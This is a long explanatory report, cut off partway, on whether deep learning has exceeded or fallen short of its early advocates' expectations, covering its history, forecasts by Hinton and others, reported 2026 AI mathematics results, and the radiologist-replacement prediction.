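# Has deep learning exceeded or fallen short of what its early advocates expected?

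## What deep learning is, who promoted it early, and what kinds of thing they predicted

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections in the network. Deep learning has dominated artificial intelligence since about 2012. For much of the half-century before that, most AI researchers thought it unpromising, and the few who disagreed made predictions about what it would achieve. Observers still disagree about whether it has exceeded those advocates' expectations, fallen short of them, or roughly matched what some of them predicted. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how the technique works, who backed it and when, and the different ways a prediction about it can be right or wrong.

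### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that input's connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a function. The most common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units form layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a "deep" network has several of them.

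In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain training with the example of a system that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. Engineers first collect a large set of pictures and label each with its category. The network gives each picture four scores, one per category, and before training the right category is unlikely to score highest. A formula measures the error, which is the distance between these scores and the desired ones. The training procedure calculates how a tiny increase in each weight would change the error, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many small batches of pictures until the average error stops falling. Finally, the engineers test the network on pictures that were not used in training.

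For example, a simple network might have one hidden unit and one output, and take in a picture of only two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0.5. The target output is 1 because the picture shows a cat. If the weights into the hidden unit are 0.4 and 0.2, and the weight from there to the output is 0.6, the hidden unit has the value 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the error is half the squared difference from the target, it is ½ × (0.3 − 1)² = 0.245.

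The next step is to calculate backwards from the output. The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Multiplying this by the hidden unit's value gives the rate for the last weight, −0.35. Multiplying −0.7 by the last weight gives the rate for the hidden unit, −0.42, and multiplying that by the brightness of each pixel gives −0.42 and −0.21 for the first two weights. All three weights have negative rates, so raising any of them lowers the error. If the procedure raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate, the weights become 0.442, 0.221 and 0.635, the output rises to about 0.35, and the error falls to about 0.21. Calculating the rates this way is called backpropagation. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, so that the result for one layer is used in the calculation for the layer below. A typical system of 2015 did the same for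 hundreds of millions of weights.

After enough of these small steps, the layers of a network trained on images usually respond to different things. The first layer detects edges, the next detects simple arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and then whole objects. Engineers used to design such detectors by hand, which took a great deal of labour and expertise. LeCun and colleagues see the key advantage of deep learning as its ability to learn these detectors from data with a general-purpose procedure.

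The cat example is supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer. Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. Its self-supervised form, now the dominant one, hides part of the data, such as the next word of a text, and trains the network to fill it in. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, compares these methods by how much information each example carries. A label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average, about ten bits for a thousand categories, and a reward also conveys only a few bits. Images, sound and video carry far more, which is their argument for learning from raw data.

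### From the perceptron to the boom

The first wave of publicity came in 1958. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had devised the perceptron, a network in which randomly wired units fed a single layer of adjustable connections. That July the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reprints the coverage. According to the New York Times, the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

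The demonstration was much more modest. A simulation on an IBM 704 computer identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran adds that it could not have distinguished squares from triangles scattered over the same field, because it compared shapes by their overlap rather than their geometry. Rosenblatt was more hopeful, and calculated that a small perceptron would have a 0.85 chance of correctly naming a new square or circle after seeing a hundred of each.

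Rosenblatt seems to have been responsible for only part of the hype. Popular Science's *From the archives* attributes to him personally the claim that brains conscious of their existence could reproduce on an assembly line. In his own article that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) did announce the imminent birth of a machine that perceives its surroundings without human training. But he wrote that a perceptron could "in principle" read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and he placed the translation of speech one stage further off. He expected no practical applications "in the immediate future" and left open whether the next stage would take "two years or ten years". He later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Judging the field against the 1958 headlines means judging it partly against publicity from a government press event.

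The reaction came from supporters of symbolic AI, who built systems from hand-written rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do. In one of their examples, a unit must switch on only when two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. The unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. To switch on for (0,0), it needs a negative *t*. To stay off for (1,0) and (0,1), neither weight can exceed *t*, so they sum to at most 2*t*, which is less than *t* because *t* is negative. The unit therefore stays off for (1,1), when it should be on. No choice of weights solves the problem for a single unit, but a network with a hidden layer solves it easily.

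Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been seeking money for bigger machines that did not seem to be leading to progress, and Papert later admitted that there was some hostility behind the project. Many people thought the book had shown that the whole neural network approach was hopeless. In a later article, Olazaran argues that this reading owed much to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority.

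Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972. In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he recalls that all but one person there told him Minsky and Papert had proved his subject to be nonsense. In his view, they had shown only the limits of networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and had implied, without proof, that nobody would find a way to train deeper ones. He kept promising his supervisor that he would switch to symbolic AI if he had no results in six months. He also thinks both sides of the British debate on AI assumed at the time that computers might become a thousand times faster but not a million times, which he still finds reasonable for its day.

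According to Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, neural networks lost favour because no one in the 1960s could work out how to train several layers. This is the usual explanation, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German researcher who led a neural network group in Switzerland, rejects it. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with training deep networks one layer at a time in Soviet Ukraine in 1965, and Shun-Ichi Amari with proposing in 1967 to train all the layers together. If he is right, methods existed, but the researchers who quarrelled over the perceptron either did not know of them or did not use them.

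Neural networks returned to favour in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could produce useful representations in hidden layers. Credit for the algorithm is also disputed. LeCun and colleagues describe several independent discoveries in the 1970s and 1980s, while Schmidhuber credits Seppo Linnainmaa, who published it in 1970. Papert conceded in *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, published in The Scientist, that neural networks had become computer science's new favourite.

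By the late 1990s, LeCun and colleagues write, most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, and researchers in computer vision and speech recognition ignored them. A common objection was that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that performs badly but that no small change improves. Hinton complains that people believed this for years without testing it, and with large networks it rarely turned out to be a problem. Some practical work continued. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recommended neural networks for reading documents and said the most important practice was getting as large a training set as possible.

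The next revival began around 2006 among researchers whom the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had brought together. Their method first trained one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learned features from which it could reconstruct the input, the second learned to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. The researchers then added an output layer and adjusted the whole network by backpropagation on labelled examples. Training the layers this way first gave the weights a sensible starting point and worked well when labels were scarce.

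Speech recognition was the first major application. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, slightly beat the best existing systems on a standard test, using graphics processors to speed up training. By 2012 Google had a version on Android phones. That same year a network from Hinton's group won the ImageNet contest in image recognition, and most of the remaining doubters in computer vision were persuaded. The boom that followed extended to language and games, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player.

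### The early advocates

In this report, the early advocates are the researchers who publicly backed deep neural networks before or soon after 2012. The best known are Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. LeCun developed the convolutional network, a design suited to images, and Bengio led a group in Montreal that worked on language and on training without labels. "The founders" usually means these three and their close students, including Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's student and a co-author of the 2012 image network. Schmidhuber was also an early advocate, but he is not part of this group.

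Deep learning's early advocates were a small minority between about 2005 and 2011, though no reliable count exists. The dominant technique of that decade was the support vector machine, a mathematically tidier method that usually worked on features chosen by hand. The CIFAR collaborators jokingly called themselves the "deep learning conspiracy", and Schmidhuber (2015) used the name against them in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He complains that the *Nature* review cites its authors' own laboratories and leaves out the pioneers. He also objects that others had been using deep networks for decades before the 2006 revival, and that his own group had trained stacked networks without labels in the early 1990s.

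He also disputes how neglected the field was before 2012. His group's convolutional networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with half the error rate of human participants, which suggests the technique had not been abandoned. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, since a method can win contests while most specialists keep using something else.

Schmidhuber grants that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest because it gives his own team a prominent place. The same caution applies to the *Nature* review, whose authors were also writing about themselves. The dispute continues in *Five Months in Munich*, where akmaier discusses new claims by Schmidhuber about 1991, this time supported by David Ha of Sakana AI. The dispute matters here because the expectations to be assessed depend on who counts as an early advocate.

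### Four kinds of prediction

Some predictions concern method, meaning which technique will work. The early advocates' central claim was of this kind, and it broadly came true, though the record is more mixed in detail. Layer-by-layer training without labels, the method that revived the field in 2006, soon became less important for making deep networks trainable. Schmidhuber reports that his team showed in 2010 that deep networks could be trained without it, and by 2015 LeCun and colleagues agreed that it was needed only for small data sets. But the broader principle of learning first from unlabelled data and adjusting afterwards returned on a huge scale in language models. Sceptics also made predictions about method. An article excerpted in *Is deep learning on the way out?* (2019) notes that a different technique had dominated in each decade since the 1950s, and reports that the machine-learning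 researcher Pedro Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different. By late 2026 no successor had displaced deep learning.

Other predictions concern what a system will be able to do, or when it will be able to do it. A prediction of capability with no date is hard to prove wrong, because its author can always ask for more time. Rosenblatt's 1958 article makes many predictions of this kind and gives almost no dates. He foresaw machines that read handwriting and translate speech, both of which now exist, but he didn't say when either would arrive. The timescales he did give were for the research itself. He expected a working model of an improved perceptron within a year, and said the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

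Predictions about consequences concern what changes once a capability exists, such as which jobs disappear, which services appear and who grows rich. Rosenblatt also made a few of these, predicting that perceptrons would prepare abstracts for scientists and that a robot passenger would describe new environments in space. Such predictions depend as much on prices, laws and habits as on technology, and an expert on neural networks may have no special insight into those other factors.

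One forecast can combine all four kinds of prediction and be right on some but wrong on others. In an invented example, a researcher predicts in 2008 that a deep network will grade sawn timber from photographs as accurately as a trained inspector by 2013, and that sawmills will then dismiss their inspectors. A deep network reaches that accuracy in 2017, but the sawmills keep their inspectors because buyers insist on a signed certificate. The researcher was right about the method and the capability, four years too early on the date, and wrong about the consequence. An admirer could truthfully call this forecast a success, and a critic could truthfully call it a failure. If a rival had said in 2008 that no network would ever manage the task, the network's accuracy would surprise the rival but not the researcher.

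People give three main answers to whether deep learning has met its early advocates' expectations. Some think it has exceeded them, because it gained difficult abilities sooner and by simpler methods than nearly all of those advocates foresaw. Others think it has fallen short, because promised abilities and changes in working life have come late or not at all. Still others think it has developed much as some people predicted from the steady growth of computing power.

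## The case that deep learning has exceeded expectations

Those who argue that deep learning has exceeded expectations cite the many well-informed observers who have said since 2022 that they had expected far less progress, or expected it much later. They also point to what AI systems can do in late 2026, especially in mathematics, and to the range of subjects in which one way of training has worked.

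### People who changed their minds

In 2009 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed AI on a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning about superhuman machines. Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled such machines out, but that for all he knew they might take thousands of years. In December 2023 he wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have taken more seriously the chance of AI transforming civilisation within a decade. He didn't think Yudkowsky had foreseen how it happened either, since Yudkowsky seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Instead, neural networks kept improving as researchers made them bigger, which neither man had expected.

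Aaronson took several AI courses between 1998 and 2003, and he reports that most experts did not predict the progress that began around 2012. Even with hindsight, he knows of no principle from which he could have predicted it. He came close in 2014, when it occurred to him that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet ought to be vastly better than the ones then available, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying it. He now thinks his mistake was to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on people who assumed that things would stay much the same.

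He ended by asking readers whether they had foreseen the boom. Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, replied "Of course not". Belkin wrote that researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress should have been impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Radically new methods, he wrote, might have taken a hundred or even a thousand years.

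Textbook learning theory helps to explain this pessimism. In it, a system's error on new examples is at most its error on the training examples plus a penalty of roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the system is. With d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, the penalty is 0.1, or ten percentage points. For a neural network, d is usually at least as large as the number of weights. With 100 million weights and the same million examples, the penalty is about 1,000 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the theory guarantees nothing about such a network. That does not prove the network will do badly, but many theorists expected it to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, very large networks worked well. Belkin concluded that the field had overestimated both its theoretical understanding and the complexity of human intelligence.

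Ernest Davis, a computer scientist known for work on common-sense reasoning, replied that in 2010, 2016 and 2019 he had not foreseen the boom. He added that around 1988 he had been certain that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, admits that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who makes bold forecasts from exponential trends, has a better forecasting record than he does. Norvig finds some of Kurzweil's reasoning thin, but leans more towards Kurzweil's side as time passes.

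Two of the founders also admitted surprise in 2023. When Hinton left Google that May, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did. Bengio told a US Senate committee that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* quotes this testimony and an interview with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He had long felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off, but by 2023 he was describing "a certain kind of terror of an oncoming tsunami".

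Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. As he remembers it, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

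### What AI systems can do in late 2026

As recently as May 2025, AI's contributions to mathematical research were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves computer programs. A team gave it 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

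On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a well-behaved flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found one in 88 hours, after exchanging almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars.

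On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below any number x. For one million it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

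Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs, two of them formally proven never to accept a false argument, had then checked the steps. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

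In theoretical computer science, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture by Leslie Valiant on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that theorists had considered it a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two still differ only in the signs of their terms. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant of an n-by-n table grows no faster than some power of n. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent.

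Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, which equals exp(k log n). The best known method takes about 2^n operations, far more than either bound. The proofs do not cover number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

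In October OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 of them. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* gives the number as 722 and adds that OpenAI has retracted some because of mistakes. One result is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that replaces the log n in the usual running time with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, and knows of no direct practical implications of any of the papers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two MIT mathematicians, write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models gained the ability to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

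The evidence on software is strong but less clear-cut. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete was doubling every seven months before 2024 and now doubles every four, which raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic from the inside for three months. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the gain to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

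Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the METR study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate is therefore much harder for outsiders to check than a proof in Lean. Salvaggio also cites Anthropic's statement in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, which is a better measure of how much Anthropic uses AI than of how capable the AI is. Other sceptics note that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

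The best-established result in science is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which learned in 2020 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem that had been open for 50 years. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, reports in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that over three million researchers now use AlphaFold's database of 200 million structures. He is hardly a neutral judge, but the work won him and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hassabis also describes a system that analysed decades of literature and independently arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing.

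### Why proofs seemed to need more than pattern recognition

An image classifier can succeed by matching a new picture to similar earlier ones. Proofs seemed different, because a single false step ruins the argument and a famous open problem has no earlier solution to imitate. In 2023 Aaronson reported that many of his academic colleagues expected language models to stop improving soon. They thought the models might automate most white-collar work but would only put old ideas through a "statistical blender" and never produce fundamentally new ones.

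Early tests seemed to support such doubts. In January 2021, researchers introduced MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and the best model solved about 7% of them. They found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. By June 2022, the best model solved 50%.

Expectations for research mathematics stayed low for longer. In 2024 ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* described AI as a long way from problems like the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao gave a reason in a March 2026 interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection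 between areas.

Even the companies' own results gave little warning that Claude and Levent Alpöge would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove this but had improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of those zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The proof came three months later. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarked that only a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035.

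Aaronson (2026) thinks these results settle an old argument. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium problems. He has no patience with people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do this, and who then name something else it must do before they will reconsider.

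The proofs do not show that AI can do everything mathematicians do. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Patel, who quotes him, accepts much of this but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. Either Ord is right and some famous problems needed less originality than mathematicians supposed, or networks have more originality than he allows. In both cases, deep learning has done more than most people in the field thought it could.

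### One recipe, many subjects

Supporters of this view point out that the same basic recipe, a network of many layers trained by backpropagation on a large number of examples, worked on very different problems. They find this more surprising than if each success had needed its own invention. The systems differ mainly in the data they use. A speech system receives sound and learns to produce words, while a language model receives the beginning of a text and learns to predict the next word. AlphaFold receives the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts where they will sit in space. A proof system receives a statement and suggests the next step. Linguists, biochemists and mathematicians might each have expected their subject to need its own theory. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* states the argument bluntly, saying that all computers needed was statistical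 regression to find patterns and a very large amount of computing power.

This is too simple. AlphaFold's designers built knowledge about proteins into its structure, and image networks long relied on the convolutional design described earlier. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized". Newer systems are more uniform, though. DeepMind built its Gemini models to handle text, audio, images, video and code together.

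A general recipe also does not guarantee a system that is good at everything. In 2023 Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold could do anything a human can. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, like the others AI had passed. In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel called that answer wise and correct. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

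Deep learning's generality is also weaker evidence of surprise among its early advocates than among everyone else, because LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were already promoting it as a general-purpose procedure in 2015. Its spread from speech to proteins and mathematical proofs bore out that claim, and only the speed and reach of that spread could have exceeded their expectations.

### Do the changes of mind prove the point?

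Published accounts by people who changed their minds may exaggerate how many were surprised, because people who were badly wrong have more reason to write an essay than people who were roughly right. Aaronson's readers offer a small check, because he asked to hear from those who had foreseen the boom as well as those who had not. Of the first dozen people to reply, five said outright that they had not foreseen it, and none said that they had. But commenters on his blog are not a representative sample of AI researchers.

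At least one of the twelve, the physicist Mark Srednicki, wrote that nothing he had seen suggested that even human-level AI was close. His test was whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a famous result about how common primes are, when given only the elementary facts the proof needs. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement, but it does not strictly pass this test, because Claude had learned from a vast body of existing mathematics.

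Since 2009, opinion has moved overall towards expecting more from AI sooner, but with setbacks. In June 2025, Patel (2025) explained that trying to get useful work out of language models had lengthened his timelines, because they did not learn on the job as people do. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that his median date for an intelligence explosion had slipped by a year, to 2028. Patel partly reversed direction 17 months later, though in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still rejects the idea that current models could automate all white-collar work.

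Some of these revisions also concern events that have not happened. Hinton and Patel brought forward the dates when they expect machines to surpass people. This shows that progress had impressed them, but their new dates could also be wrong.

The larger problem is that most of the people who changed their minds were never early advocates. Aaronson had studied AI but worked on quantum computing and complexity theory, Hofstadter had long expected slow progress, and Belkin was describing what theorists expected. Their statements are good evidence that deep learning exceeded the expectations of informed outsiders. Of the people quoted here, only Hinton and Bengio were early advocates. Both were surprised, but two statements from 2023 cannot establish what the founders as a whole had expected. The list of deficiencies they published in 2021 is a better guide.

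### How much credit belongs to the networks

Few of the most impressive results came from a network alone. AlphaGo combined networks with reinforcement learning and search, which explores possible sequences of moves. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, used the same combination in 2024. Together with a companion system for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, one short of a gold medal. Patel's memory that models could barely solve competition problems in 2024 fits general-purpose models but not AlphaProof. According to ZME Science, the team trained another network to translate a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language Lean. AlphaProof then learned by trial and error, using Lean to detect its mistakes.

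A proof checker can make a network much more likely to complete a long proof correctly. Suppose a network gets each step right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that a proof of 1,000 steps contains no mistake is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker rejects every wrong step at once and the network tries again, the network needs about 1,010 attempts at steps on average to finish the proof. Real proofs are harder, since a valid step can still lead nowhere. But a checker is of little use if the network rarely suggests correct steps. If only one suggestion in a million were right, the same proof would take about a billion attempts.

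Reinforcement learning is one way to train a deep network, so its successes count as successes for deep learning. Search and proof checkers come from logic and symbolic AI, and their contribution counts against the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger networks, more data and more computation alone will produce most of the hoped-for abilities. Aaronson's 2023 phrase "pure scaling of neural networks" describes the rise of chatbots better than the mathematics of 2026.

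Human mathematicians deserve credit too. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. In the note quoted by Zvi, Alpöge writes that he chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has an interest in praising it, though his account leaves less credit for himself.

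## The case that deep learning has fallen short

When the deep learning boom began, people outside universities heard that computers would soon read medical scans and drive cars. Few of them were hoping for proofs in pure mathematics. Critics, including some early advocates, point out that the promised changes came late or on a much smaller scale than forecast. They also complain that networks need too much data, make confident mistakes, cope badly with the physical world and reveal little about the brain.

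### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In late 2016, at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists now, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. According to Data Skeptic, a podcast that covered the remark in 2017, he added that "it might be ten years". In The New Republic's version, he went on to say there were "plenty of radiologists already".

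The economist Joshua Gans attended the talk and found the argument compelling at the time. He recalls that Bengio and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. According to The Decoder, the video shows Sutton nodding in agreement.

The five-year period ended in 2021 and the ten-year period in 2026, but radiologists are still in short supply. The number working in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old. The United Kingdom has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, and forecasters expect the gap to reach 40% by 2028.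 The often-quoted shortage of 600 workers around San Francisco, which Jones (2026) describes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, is less relevant because it concerns the technologists who take the images, not the doctors who interpret them.

Pay has risen too. In the medical news site Medscape's annual survey of American doctors, the 2026 average for radiologists was $571,000, up 9%, though only about 177 radiologists took part, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Radiology was the third-best-paid specialty in 2025, with an average of $526,000, according to Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty* (2025). The researcher Deena Mousa ranked it second in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, before Medscape corrected its figures. The $526,000 average was about 50% more than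 in 2015. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real gain was a little over a tenth.

American hospitals are also still training radiologists. They offered 1,478 training places in March 2026, 5% more than a year earlier, although Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that fewer people applied. Applicants filled 148 of the 156 diagnostic places that begin straight after medical school, according to AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

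Hinton has revised his forecast several times. The New Republic reports that in 2023 he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said at another event that he had been off by a factor of about three, which would extend his original forecast from five years to about 15, or around 2031.

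Hinton gave his fullest explanation of his 2016 prediction about radiologists in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* in June 2026. His idea of the job came from a former student, a doctor who didn't much like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans. Hinton also hadn't considered that cheaper scans would lead doctors to order more. He still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans and leave radiologists a few very tricky ones. He remembered making the 2016 remark in a hospital lecture, not in public, but a video shows him making it on a conference stage. He may have said it in both places.

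### The prediction and the advice

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over reading images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, regulators and patients would behave, which he had no special knowledge of.

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was risky even if his prediction was right. A new American doctor needs a year of general medicine and four years of radiology training to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees that year, no new radiologists would have qualified after about 2021. By Hinton's longer estimate of ten years, deep learning might still have been five years from outperforming radiologists.

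Some students took the warning seriously. A trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Robert Wachter reports in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020. Four years later, the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

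Later accounts often make Hinton's forecast broader than it was. AuntMinnie says he claimed AI would do everything radiologists can do, and Quiroz-Gutierrez says he declared that AI would soon kill the profession. A reader in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took him to mean that radiologists should be "completely replaceable" by November 2026, apart from legal requirements. Hinton's recorded forecast was only that deep learning would do better than radiologists. But his advice to stop training radiologists implied the broader forecast, because it makes little sense to stop training people for a job unless the job is about to shrink.

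### How well AI reads scans

The prediction came true early on single, well-defined tasks. CheXNet, a network released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, can detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa. But such tools can be as much as 20 percentage points less accurate on images from other hospitals, where the equipment and patients differ.

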